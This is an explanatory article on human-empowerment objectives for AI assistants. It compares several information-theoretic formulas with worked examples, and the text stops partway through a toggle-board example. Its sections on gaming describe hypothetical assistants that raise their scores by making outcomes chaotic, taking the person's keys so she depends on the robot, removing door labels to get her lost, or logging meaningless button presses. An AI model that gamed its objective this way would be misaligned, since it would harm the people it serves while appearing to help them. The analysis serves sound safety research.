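# How an AI assistant could game the objective of empowering a human

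## What a human-empowerment objective measures, and what human it assumes

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for AI assistants. An assistant with this objective acts so that a person can bring about more things, or bring them about more dependably, whatever the person turns out to want. It does not try to work out what the person wants and then deliver it. Researchers have written several formulas for this kind of power, most of them borrowed from information theory, and have used them to steer simulated robots, game characters and a copilot for a simulated moon lander. The formulas make very different assumptions about the person, although they look similar, and a robot that maximises one of them can end up doing things that another would penalise.

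*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this objective with a person facing four doors, A to D, operated by a robot that does not know where the person is heading. Door A is too small for the person to get through, and doors C and D lead to the same place. The person wants to go through C. A robot that infers goals mistakenly settles on B and opens that door, which does not help. A robot that aims to empower the person opens B and C and leaves the other two shut, because the person cannot use A and D is redundant.

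The usual way to build an assistant is to have it infer the person's goal. In the standard formal version, an "assistance game", the assistant must learn the person's reward function from their behaviour. Du and colleagues argue that this can fail if the assistant has a false model of how people act, or if the true goal is missing from its list of candidates. In their grid-world simulation, a wrong guess can persist. The assistant pushes a heavy block onto the spot the person wants to reach, the person waits next to it, and the waiting gives the assistant no new evidence. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add the more basic worry that people's goals change and that behaviour may not be enough to identify them.

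There is also a motive that has nothing to do with errors. Suppose heavy objects block a hallway. A robot could carry the person through, or it could move the objects so that the person can walk. Both get the person to the other end, but only clearing the way leaves the person in charge of where to go next. (None of this makes goal inference a bad idea across the board. Where the list of candidate goals was short and correct, Du and colleagues found that inference got people to their goal faster.)

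With a human-empowerment objective, the designer doesn't have to say what the person wants, but does have to say what it means to be *able* to do something. That requires an assumption about what the person would do with the available options.

### Bits, mutual information and channel capacity

Most of the formulas measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds. A choice among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits of uncertainty, and a choice among k equally likely rooms has log₂ k. The uncertainty is lower if some rooms are likelier than others. The general formula is the entropy, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. If a person chooses between two rooms and picks the same one nine times in ten, the entropy is only 0.47 bits.

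Now write A for the person's action and S′ for the state of the world afterwards. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H(S′) is the uncertainty about the outcome for an observer who has not seen the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen it. Take two doors, and a person who tries each of them half the time. If the chosen door always opens, the outcome is worth 1 bit beforehand and nothing remains uncertain after the choice, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a random door opens whatever the person does, it is zero. If the chosen door opens nine times in ten and the other one opens otherwise, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A fault rate of 10% thus costs almost half the information, which is a steeper penalty than most people would guess.

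Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Someone who always uses the left door scores zero, because the outcome was never in doubt, even if the right-hand door works perfectly. Channel capacity removes this dependence. It is the largest mutual information over all possible ways of distributing the actions:

capacity = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The term comes from the theory of communication, where a sender puts signals into a channel and a receiver gets them out, possibly garbled. Here the person's action is the signal, the physical world is the channel, and the future state is what arrives. Suppose doors B, C and D are all open. A person who uses the three doors equally often ends up behind C or D two times in three, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any pattern of door use can give, is 1 bit,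 and the person would reach it by using B half the time. The capacity is also 1 bit with D shut, so the robot gets no extra reward for opening D.

In a world without randomness, capacity is log₂ of the number of outcomes the person can tell apart and bring about at will. In a noisy world, it is the rate at which a sender with a well-chosen code could get information through over very many uses of the channel, and no single action achieves that rate.

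### From an agent's own options to another's

Empowerment began as a theory of what an animal or robot might want for itself. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) looked for a utility function that would suit any creature in any setting. It proposed empowerment, defined as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. The paper's rule of thumb was to "keep your options open". An agent with a hundred possible actions has zero empowerment if it perceives the same result from all of them.

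Their main illustration is an agent on an infinite grid that can step in four directions or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. A fixed box slightly lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks some routes. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent position and box position now counts as a separate outcome. This gain disappears if the agent can't sense the box, even though the physics is the same. The only change is in what counts as an outcome, which someone has to decide in every version of the idea.

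Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws that would not require a robot to understand words like "harm". One of its three components is that the robot keeps a *human's* empowerment high. In their simulation, a laser beam bars the human's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being hurt. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the human can then pass, and low when the robot stands right beside the human, in the way. When the robot is far off, its exact position makes no difference. Blocking the beam raises the human's empowerment only when the human is near enough to the beam to use the gap.

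Du and colleagues tried the proposal with real users in 2020, replacing the capacity with a stand-in that was faster to compute, because the true value took too long to calculate while a person was at the controls. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques followed in 2022 with *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. According to the summary in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), that paper treats altruism as preserving another agent's choices and again uses the diversity of reachable states in place of capacity. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the best conceivable behaviour with the person's actual behaviour, which made it possible to estimate the quantity from recorded interaction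 in much larger environments.

In a proposal that first appeared in 2025, Heitzig and Potham dropped the channel-based measure. They argue that a purely information-theoretic quantity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, and that attaining goals is a large part of what people mean by power. Their measure considers every goal a person might have, without guessing which ones the person does have.

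### Four formulas and the human in each

The cheapest of the four is the reachable-state measure. The assistant simulates many short futures in which the person acts at random, and looks at where they end:

reachable-state measure = log₂ (number of distinct end states)

Du and colleagues computed this in their grid world from 1,000 simulated futures. Where positions vary continuously, every end state differs slightly from the others, so counting them is uninformative. For those cases they used the variance of the end states from ten random futures at a time. They added the result to the assistant's reward as a bonus, with a coefficient that sets its weight against ordinary requirements such as avoiding collisions.

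The assumed human has no goal or knowledge and acts at random. This is harmless when counting reachable cells in a deterministic grid, because enough random actions will find them all, and the count then matches the capacity. It becomes a problem when there is noise, because the formula doesn't distinguish an end state the person chose from one that happened by luck. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy needs noise to be small and similar in every state.

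Empowerment itself is the capacity from above, evaluated from the current state s:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A can be a single action or a sequence of several. It is fair to ask whether this formula assumes any human at all. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues insist that the maximising distribution is only a device for scoring the state, and does not predict what anyone will do. In the same spirit, Salge and Polani say that the calculation treats the controller as completely free to choose any sequence of actions. True enough, but the resulting number is still the influence that a particular kind of user could exert: one who knows exactly what every action does, including the odds where there are odds, and who never slips. A panel of 1,000 working switches, each with its own effect, is worth about 10 bits whether or not anybody has labelled the switches. For a designer,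 that is the assumption that matters.

Effective empowerment drops the maximisation:

effective empowerment = expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Here Aₜ is the person's action at time t, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later moments count for less. Myers and colleagues compute the mutual information under the policies the person and the assistant actually follow. They prove a link between the total and the person's expected reward, under strong assumptions about the person.

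The paper presents the method as needing no model of the human, which is right in the sense that nobody has to write one down. The method relies instead on the person's recorded behaviour, including their habits and mistakes. The paper also equates the mutual information with the distance between the average future and the furthest future that any action can produce. This holds only if the person happens to distribute their actions in the capacity-achieving way. For everyone else, the mutual information is the average distance between the average future and the futures each action produces, weighted by how often the person takes that action, so a rarely used option counts for little.

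Individual power takes more setting up. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. For each goal, goal-attainment capability is the discounted probability that the person would reach it *if they pursued it*:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(s′, g) at the next state s′

and it is zero if the episode has ended with the goal unmet. The expectation runs over the assistant's behaviour and over the human model, which specifies how the person would act when pursuing g. Individual power then combines the goals:

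individual power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g in the goal family

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from axioms. A goal that the person cannot reach must add nothing to the total. Moving capability from a hard-to-reach goal to an easier one must raise the total, so that a person who chooses between two certain outcomes has more power than one who chooses between two coin tosses. Discounting every goal alike must not change which of two situations ranks higher, and the total for two unrelated situations must be the sum of their separate totals. Together with some technical conditions, these axioms imply the logarithm, the power function and an exponent ζ above 1. Their axioms do not fully determine the capability formula, and they say they chose the simplest version that fits.

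They suggest ζ = 2 for symmetry. A person with full control over k outcomes scores log₂ k bits. If the same outcome occurs whatever the person does, the score is 0. If a fair lottery picks among the k outcomes and the person has no say, each capability is 1/k and the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. At ζ = 2 this equals −log₂ k, the negative of the full-control score, which seems fitting when chance alone determines the outcome. The argument rests more on neatness than necessity, and a designer could defend another value.

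The human in this formula pursues each goal in turn, with limited rationality. Heitzig and Potham mostly use a "Boltzmann-rational" person, who picks better actions more often than worse ones by a factor that grows with a parameter β, or a person who picks the best action except for slips at a fixed rate. They also sketch a richer model that mixes such deliberate choice with habit and social norms. The assistant never forms a belief about which goal the person really holds. (The full objective goes on to combine individual power across people and over time, with extra weight on those who have least. The assistant then chooses higher-scoring actions with higher probability, without always taking the top one.)

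A case that Salge and Polani report suggests that the choice of assumed human affects behavior in practice. A computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game was trying to keep its own empowerment high, and the player could shoot arrows that would kill it. The companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, so it kept out of the player's line of fire and tended to stay away. The researchers then kept the game and the formula the same but changed the model to assume that the player would not do anything that killed the companion, and the companion became less inclined to flee.

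### One lobby, four scores

A small calculation shows how much the four measures can differ. A visitor comes to a library every morning to use the reading room. The lobby has four unmarked doors, each leading to a different room. A robot operates the doors, and the visitor points at the one she wants opened. She only half remembers the floor plan, so whichever room she wants, she is three times as likely to point at its door as at any particular wrong one. With two doors in use, she points correctly 75% of the time, and with four, 50%.

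The robot can operate the lobby doors in three ways. It can use only two doors (the reading room and one other) and always open the one she points at. It can do the same with all four doors. Or it can use all four doors with a bad camera, so that it opens the door she points at 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, the example has one choice, no discounting, and one goal per room. The lobby is not a goal, a simplification Heitzig and Potham also make when they compare their measure with capacity.

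The reachable-state measure is a matter of counting rooms: 1 bit for two doors, and 2 bits for four doors with either camera.

Empowerment gives the same result for the sound doors. With the bad camera, the user would achieve capacity by pointing at each door equally often. The outcome would then have 2 bits of entropy, but 1.36 of those bits would come from camera noise. Empowerment is the remaining 0.64 bits, less than the 1 bit that two sound doors provide.

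Calculating effective empowerment requires knowing how the visitor actually behaves. She wants the reading room every day. With four sound doors, she points at it half the time and at each of the others one time in six, so her effective empowerment is the entropy of those choices, 1.79 bits. With two sound doors, the same method gives 0.81 bits. With the bad camera, she lands in the reading room 40% of the time and in each other room 20% of the time. The entropy of where she lands is 1.92 bits, but the camera accounts for 1.36 of them, which leaves an effective empowerment of about 0.57 bits.

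For individual power the robot goes through the rooms one by one and works out how often she would get there if she wanted to. With two sound doors each capability is 0.75, and log₂(2 × 0.75²) = 0.17 bits. With four sound doors each is 0.5, and log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0. With the bad camera each falls to 0.4, and the score is −0.64 bits. (That this mirrors the empowerment figure is an accident of rounding.)

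After a few months, the visitor has learned the plan and never points at the wrong door. The table shows her before and after she learned it.

| Score in bits | Two sound doors | Four sound doors | Four doors, bad camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable-state measure | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 1 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Effective empowerment, newcomer | 0.81 | 1.79 | 0.57 |
| Effective empowerment, after learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
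| Individual power (ζ = 2), newcomer | 0.17 | 0 | −0.64 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2), after learning | 1 | 2 | 0.97 |

A robot that maximises the reachable-state measure has no reason to repair its camera. One that maximises empowerment has reason to seek four doors and a good camera, regardless of what the visitor knows about the building.

The rows for effective empowerment show an odd result. The newcomer scores 1.79 bits with four working doors because she keeps ending up in the wrong room. She has only one goal, so all the variety in her behaviour comes from mistakes. Once she knows her way, her behaviour stops varying and her score is zero, however well the doors work. A person with many different errands would still score above zero, and Myers and colleagues have in mind a longer stream of behaviour than one repeated choice. Still, the formula cannot distinguish purposeful variety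 from confusion.

By contrast, individual power rises from 0 to 2 bits as she learns. For the newcomer it also ranks two doors above four, because a bigger menu misleads her more often than it helps. Heitzig and Potham derive a general rule that, with k reliable options and a Boltzmann-rational chooser, the best menu size is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). The visitor's three-to-one ratio is e^β, so the rule gives 2. The measure doesn't determine whether locking two rooms because a newcomer mixes up the doors is considerate or patronising. Labelling the doors would plainly be better, and individual power is the only one of the four measures that would reward the robot for doing that.

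Which option scores higher also depends on the exponent ζ. For the visitor who knows the plan, four doors with the bad camera score 0.97 bits at ζ = 2, just under the 1 bit for two sound doors. At ζ = 1, the four doors would score log₂(4 × 0.7) = 1.49 bits, well above the two sound doors.

Because the lobby is an invented example, it is useful to compare the scores in randomly generated settings too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did this with 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which a person chooses once among eight actions that lead by chance to five outcomes. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that, in this set-up, always puts them in the same order as individual power with ζ = 1. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation) was 0.58, which is real but loose agreement. These conditions favoured agreement,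 because the person was perfectly rational and every outcome was a possible goal.

### What counts as gaming

An assistant *games* an objective when it raises the score without raising what the designers wanted the score to measure, which here is a person's ability to bring about what that person might want. No formula for that ability is generally accepted, so nobody can detect gaming by comparing the score with a correct measurement. Designers can instead look for cases where a plain description of events makes it clear that the person is no better off, and then check whether the score went up.

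One way the assistant can game the objective is to create chaos by making the world more erratic, or more sensitive to small differences in what the person does, so that more outcomes follow. In the library, the reachable-state measure doubles when the robot goes from two reliable doors to four doors with a bad camera, but the visitor who knows the building now reaches the reading room 70% of the time instead of every time.

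Another is dependence. Effective empowerment, individual power and the form of empowerment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use all include the assistant's behaviour in the calculation, so they measure what the person can do while the assistant is working. Suppose the visitor, now sure of her way, once had keys to two of the rooms, and the robot collected the keys when it took over all four doors. Her empowerment and individual power both rose from 1 bit to 2, but if the robot breaks down, she can't enter any room. The dependence gap is the quantity to watch. It is her power with the assistant working minus her power without it, which here is 2 bits.

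In the last route, the assistant leaves the options alone and changes how the person uses them, or how the human model predicts they will. Suppose the library had labelled its four doors, the camera works, and the visitor walks straight to the reading room each morning, so her effective empowerment is zero. A robot would raise it to 1.79 bits by taking the labels down and getting her lost again.

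## Checking for rewards for chaos and noise

The library robot's bad camera made it unreliable, which doubled one of its scores. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an anonymous paper written for a research contest called The Agency Challenge, argues more generally that measuring a person's power by counting the states they could reach gives the assistant a reason to make the world more chaotic.

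The paper gives two examples in which a person can reach an enormous number of states but can't get the one they want. In the first, three stars orbit each other, and the person has a small amount of energy for pushing them around. Because the system is chaotic, tiny nudges now can produce a great many different arrangements in the distant future, but the person can't predict which nudge produces which arrangement. In the second, the person holds a scrambled Rubik's cube. They could put it into any of its arrangements with a limited number of turns, but most people don't know which turns.

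A good measure, the paper concludes, would capture whether people can reach a particular state once they set out to reach it. It suggests taking many possible aims, working out how well the person would do at each of them when trying, and averaging the results. (Individual power follows much the same plan.)

The argument is sound as far as counting states goes, but it conflates two reasons a person may fail to steer the future. The first is that chance interferes. The second is that, even without chance, the future may depend so sensitively on the person's actions that nobody could aim for a particular outcome. A designer who replaces the count of states with channel capacity solves only the first problem.

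### Chance widens the spread and lowers the capacity

Suppose the assistant puts a roulette wheel between the person's actions and their outcomes. Random simulated futures then end in more states, so the reachable-state measure rises, whether it uses the number of end states or their variance. The capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes falls, because the wheel adds to the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. Adding noise to an outcome can never raise this capacity.

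*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between two ways of motivating an artificial agent. In an older proposal, causal entropic forcing, the agent maximises the entropy of its future trajectories. In the paper's variant, the agent gives the system one kick and maximises the information the trajectory carries about that kick, so variability outside its control no longer counts. A simulation in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) agrees with the theory. For an agent in a ring-shaped world, two-step empowerment collapsed as noise rose and repairs became more demanding, and it grew steadily with a skill that reduced slipping.

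The roulette wheel would raise the variance that Du and colleagues use as a stand-in for empowerment. Their condition that noise be small and similar in every state keeps noise from changing how the states rank, because noise of the same size everywhere adds the same amount to every state's variance. For a simulated pendulum, they show that the variance and the known empowerment both peak at the upright position. But an assistant that can change the amount of noise can violate the condition.

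### Sensitivity can raise the capacity itself

Chaotic systems stretch small differences into large ones. A channel with a single action is enough to show what stretching does to capacity. (It is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular machine.) Let a be the size of a push that someone gives a ball, and let the later state be

s′ = g(a + w) + v

Here g is the stretching factor. The disturbance w, with variance W, enters together with the push, so the stretching magnifies both equally. The observation noise v, with variance V, enters after the stretching and limits how finely anyone can distinguish results. Both w and v follow a bell curve. The variance of the pushes, which engineers call the power of the signal, is at most P.

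A bell-curve quantity with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²). For an observer who has not seen the push, the variance of the outcome is g²P + g²W + V. For one who has seen it, the variance is g²W + V. Subtract the second entropy from the first, and the constants cancel:

capacity = ½ log₂(1 + g²P / (g²W + V))

This is the maximum if the pushes follow a bell curve, because a bell curve has the most entropy of any distribution with the same variance. The table uses P = 1, W = 0.0001 and V = 1. "Reach" is the standard deviation of where the pushes send the ball, and "typical miss" is the standard deviation around the spot a fully informed person aims at.

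| g² | Reach | Typical miss | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.41 | 6.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10.05 | 6.64 |

Capacity depends on the ratio of reach to miss. Once the reach is well above the miss, each doubling of g adds almost one bit, as long as g²W is small compared with V. When g²W is much larger than V, capacity levels off at ½ log₂(1 + P/W), or 6.64 bits, because stretching magnifies the disturbance as much as the push.

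Chance affects the same channel differently. When g² and V are both 1, the final states have a variance of about 2. Raising V to 100 increases the variance to 101 but lowers the capacity to 0.007 bits. Raising g² to 100 instead, with V kept at 1, also gives a variance of 101, but the capacity is 3.32 bits. An objective that uses variance as a stand-in for capacity would score these two cases the same, although the person's push determines almost none of the final state in the first case and almost all of it in the second.

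In a chaotic system, stretching makes small differences grow on average by a factor of e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If this factor replaces g, the capacity soon rises linearly with the horizon, by about 1.44λ bits per unit of time, until the disturbances have grown enough to stop the rise. So an assistant that looks further ahead has more to gain from chaos.

Tiomkin and colleagues establish the link for systems with many dimensions and long sequences of small actions. Their formula adds up terms like the one above, one for each direction the actions can move the system, and gives most of the limited strength to the directions that stretch most. For a single action and a very long horizon, what they call control Lyapunov exponents describe the stretching. These are ordinary Lyapunov exponents restricted to the directions the agent can influence. The approximation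 holds only while the differences stay small. In a bounded world the stretched paths eventually fold back over one another, so capacity can't keep growing even without disturbances.

A maximiser that seeks out sensitivity can stabilise a system instead of making it turbulent. Tiomkin and colleagues built controllers that used the equations of motion to raise their own empowerment. One of them, limited to 1 newton-metre of torque, swung a pendulum up from rest in about 13 seconds and then balanced it at the top with very small torques. The same procedure balanced a double pendulum, which can move chaotically, with a motor only at the middle joint. Du and colleagues likewise report that their assistant learned to stabilise the simulated moon lander. According to the chaos argument, an assistant has an incentive to create chaos, but whether it does so depends on what else it could do to raise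 the score.

Still, the pendulum example is only partly reassuring for a human user. The pendulum is most sensitive at the top because the smallest push decides which way it falls. That suits a controller that recalculates its torque at every step, but an assistant using the same score on a person's behalf could steer towards a similar tipping point and leave the person to keep things stable.

### What the noise terms mean for a person

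For a real person, w covers a trembling hand, a mistimed press, a gust of wind, or someone bumping her elbow. The ceiling of 6.64 bits depends only on P and W, so an assistant can raise it by steadying her hand or giving her a stronger tool, but not by stretching.

The quantity v could stand for the person's eyesight, the smallest difference she cares about, or the precision of the assistant's sensors. The choice matters because g and V enter the formula only as g²/V, so making V 10,000 times smaller has the same effect as making g² 10,000 times larger. An assistant that calculates the score at the resolution of its high-precision camera could therefore credit her with 6.14 bits in the unstretched world, although she has half a bit at the resolution of her own eyes.

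*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves a general version of this for deterministic worlds. An agent's control over what it observes cannot exceed its control over the state, and can be less if the agent can't tell apart some of the states it can bring about. If the objective is supposed to empower a person, V should presumably reflect what she can sense and what she cares about.

The designer can't avoid the choice by leaving out the observation noise, v. The disturbance goes through the same stretching as the action, so with v = 0, g cancels out of the formula and every degree of stretching gets the same score. Tiomkin and colleagues call observation noise essential for comparing states for this reason. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes it partly to keep the capacity finite.

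Neither noise term accounts for what the person doesn't know. The formula contains g only as g², so the capacity is the same whether a push to the left sends the ball left or right. But that direction is the main thing a person needs to know when choosing a push. Suppose g is 100 in size, she doesn't know its sign, and she wants the ball 100 units to the right. She has to guess which way to push, and half the time she will miss by 200. In the unstretched world, a wrong guess with a push of the same strength would make her miss by 2.

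### Aiming without knowing the rule

Another example involves no noise, only the person's ignorance. A person rolls a marble down a table and nudges it three times on the way, each time to the left or right. On a smooth table, the marble lands in the left-hand cup if at least two nudges are to the left, and in the right-hand cup otherwise. The assistant could set pins in the table so that each of the eight possible sequences of nudges sends the marble into a different cup. The same sequence always leads to the same cup, but the person can't work out which sequence leads where.

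In the table below, a whole sequence counts as one choice, each cup is one goal, ζ is 2, and there is no discounting.

| Score in bits | Smooth table | Table with pins |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable-state measure | 1 | 3 |
| Empowerment | 1 | 3 |
| Effective empowerment, if she nudges at random | 1 | 3 |
| Individual power, human modelled as not knowing the pins | 1 | −3 |
| Individual power, human modelled as knowing the pins | 1 | 3 |

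If the modelled human doesn't know the rule, she reaches whichever cup she wants one time in eight, and the formula gives log₂(8 × (1/8)²) = −3. If she knows it, she reaches every cup with certainty, and the formula gives log₂ 8 = 3. Only the human model differs between the two cases, so it determines whether chaos is rewarded. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice, with a fully rational human, one goal per outcome and ζ = 1, individual power is at least as large as capacity. A designer who assumes such a human brings back the reward for chaos that came with capacity.

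(The score of −3 requires leaving the starting state out of the goals. Heitzig and Potham's own axioms put every state into some goal, which rules out negative scores. Adding one goal that the starting state already satisfies changes the scores to 1.58 for the smooth table, and 0.17 or 3.17 for the pins. The order stays the same.)

The 2023 paper's proposal gives the same order. If each cup's worth to the person is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then on average the better of two cups is worth 0.56, the best of eight is worth 1.42, and a cup chosen blindly is worth 0. So the pins are worth more than the smooth table to someone who knows them, but worth nothing on average to someone who doesn't.

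This bears on a formal argument for empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers worlds with finitely many states and random rewards that favour no state in advance. It proves that the average reward from the best available behaviour is at least a fixed fraction of the information that the agent's repertoire of behaviours carries into the future. But the agent picks the best behaviour after the reward is known, which requires knowing where each behaviour leads. At the table with pins, the guarantee applies to someone who has the list of results.

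The objective scores the chaotic pins above the smooth table only if the modelled human knows enough to reach the cup she wants with a probability c greater than 0.5, because 8c² must exceed 2. This threshold rises with the exponent ζ, from 0.25 at ζ = 1 to 0.71 at ζ = 4.

A designer could easily go wrong here by treating slips as if they were ignorance. Heitzig and Potham's usual humans, Boltzmann-rational or slipping at a fixed rate, make mistakes but favour the right answer, so in effect they know the rule. Take a Boltzmann chooser who is twenty times as likely to use any right sequence as any wrong one. She scores 0.86 bits at the smooth table and 2.13 bits at the table with pins, and the pins win for any ratio above five to one. Allowing for human error is therefore not enough to stop the objective from rewarding chaos. Heitzig and Potham's framework has room for models of what people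 know, but the designer has to put the ignorance in. (Whether the assistant's beliefs about the person are accurate is a separate problem.)

The capacity calculation could also account for the person's ignorance. The standard formula conditions on the actual state of the world, which includes the positions of the pins. If the assistant calculates from what the person knows instead, each sequence leads to each cup with probability 1/8, so the mutual information is zero however she chooses, and the smooth table scores higher, 1 bit to 0. This seems to fix the problem, but the designer now needs a model of the person's knowledge, and much of capacity's appeal was that it seemed not to need one.

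### People can learn some rules

The example assumed that the person can't work out the pins, but she could write down where each sequence leads. Once she has recorded m of the eight results, she can achieve m goals with certainty and must guess among the rest, so her individual power is log₂(m + 1/(8 − m)). Her power is −3 at the start, 0.19 after one result and 1.12 after two, which is more than the smooth table offers. This seems right, since she now has two dependable cups, as with the smooth table, and can also gamble on the others. An assistant that kept every baffling device away from people would also keep away devices they could learn to use, such as pianos.

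Her notes are useful only if she can start from the same position and repeat a sequence exactly. She can't do either with the three stars, because she can't return them to an earlier arrangement, and any error in her nudge grows by the same factor as the nudge itself.

The Rubik's cube falls in between. It has about 43 quintillion arrangements, or 65 bits, and nobody could list them. But it follows regular rules, and a short booklet can teach a method for solving it. Reading the booklet leaves the cube's capacity at 65 bits, because the capacity formula already assumes a perfect user. Individual power rises if the model of the human accounts for her having read it, so an assistant that maximises individual power has a reason to give her the booklet.

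So the reply holds for systems that repeat themselves or have a structure that people can grasp, and a designer would need to model how quickly real people learn them. Heitzig and Potham's long-term formula is cautious here because it gives extra weight to the times when a person has least power. An early period of helplessness therefore counts for more than an equally long period of mastery afterwards.

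### Coarser descriptions of states

Designers could also tell the assistant to ignore fine differences between states, which amounts to raising V in the stretched channel. Raising V from 1 to 10,000 lowers the score of a world with g² = 10,000 from 6.14 bits to 0.5. But a world with g² = 100,000,000 now scores 6.14 bits, and a chaotic system reaches that degree of stretching just by running for about 4.6/λ longer. A coarser description therefore mainly delays high scores from this kind of chaos, and the ceiling stays the same.

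Coarsening works better when there are few outcomes to begin with. Suppose the assistant distinguishes only the four cups on the left from the four on the right. The capacity of the table with pins falls to 1 bit, the same as the smooth table. This removes the reward for chaos but doesn't penalize it, even though a person who doesn't know the pins can't choose left over right. With the same two coarse goals, her individual power is −1 bit at the table with pins and 1 bit at the smooth table.

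Coarser descriptions do remove credit for distinctions too small to matter. Ji and colleagues prove that in some worlds where states vary continuously, any number of distinguishable behaviours all lead to nearly the same place, so empowerment can grow without limit. Yet if a person's reward changes only gradually from one state to the next, she gains almost nothing from being able to choose between these behaviours. A larger V would remove those distinctions. The three stars pose the opposite problem, because the nudges eventually make huge differences that somebody might care about a great deal.

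### Letting the person react

Most calculations of empowerment are open-loop, meaning that the person fixes a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without reacting to what happens. *Empowerment* (2013), a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, noted this and reported an example in which feedback increased the score. Suppose a fault has an even chance each morning of swapping two of the library's doors, and a lamp shows whether it has. A visitor who must choose a door before looking at the lamp has no control over which room she enters, and scores 0 bits. If she can look first, she can pick the room, and scores 1 bit. An open-loop measure therefore undervalues anything people control by correcting as they go, such as a bicycle.

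A feedback-aware capacity adds up what the actions so far contribute to each new state:

capacity with feedback = max over ways of reacting of Σₜ I(A₁…Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀…Sₜ₋₁)

The sum is called directed information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains that it suits systems with feedback and equals ordinary mutual information when information flows in only one direction. In 2025, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani published a measure called process empowerment that takes feedback into account. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a similar measure.

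As a defence against chaos, this has an awkward property. The capacity with feedback is never lower than the open-loop capacity, since carrying out a fixed plan is one of the ways of reacting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call their version "the most generous choice" of a measure of available influence. It can still change how two worlds compare. In a deterministic world it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, whole paths included. If every nudge visibly moves the marble, both tables allow eight different paths, and both score 3 bits. The pins no longer win, but the person who can't aim at them still counts as having as much control as at the smooth table. (The smooth table gets its extra 2 bits from differences in the marble's path that may interest nobody.)

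The maximisation again assumes an ideal user, who in this version also reacts perfectly to everything that happens. An astronomer with good equations and frequent observations might steer the three stars quite well by small corrections, and for her the high score would be fair. Individual power also allows for reactions, because its human model predicts what the person would do in each state, but the three stars raise that score only to the extent that the modelled person can steer them.

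## Checking for rewards for useless options and scrambled controls

At the table with pins, the person couldn't predict where a nudge would send the marble. But influence can also be worthless when its effects are perfectly predictable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes someone who follows an agent around and writes down everything it does. Because the notes match the actions exactly, the agent has the highest empowerment its set of actions allows, even if nothing else in the world responds to it.

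A second example in the paper shows the opposite error. An agent has a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes. It can press the button or leave it alone, so the button is worth at most one bit, the same as the switch on a bedside lamp. The paper was considering empowerment as something to *penalise*, in robots that ought to leave their surroundings alone, and it concluded that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, which is different from how much the control matters. (A penalty could also backfire. A robot might smash a vase to get rid of the option of breaking it later.)

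Both errors carry over to an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment. If she has a panel of 100 buttons that do nothing, her empowerment is zero. If the assistant then starts logging her button presses, each press changes the state of the world by adding an entry to the log, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The reachable-state measure rises in the same way. Effective empowerment becomes the entropy of her presses, which is highest if she presses buttons at random. Individual power does not change, provided that none of the goals concerns the log's contents.

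A designer could leave the log file out of the state description. That works only for records the designer knows about, and anything that changes when the person acts is a record of what she did.

### A board of toggles outscores four open rooms

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this worry is justified. In their example, a person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it and wants to get into one of them. The hub also has a board of seven toggles, whose positions matter to nobody. At each of three steps, she can head for a room, flip one toggle or wait. Nothing happens by chance. The robot must either let the toggles work and block the rooms, or let her into the rooms and freeze the toggles.

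If the toggles work, she can flip any one of the seven at each step or leave the board as it is. Heading for a blocked room has the same result as waiting, so each step has eight distinguishable results, and three steps have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories. Her empowerment is then log₂ 512, or 9 bits.

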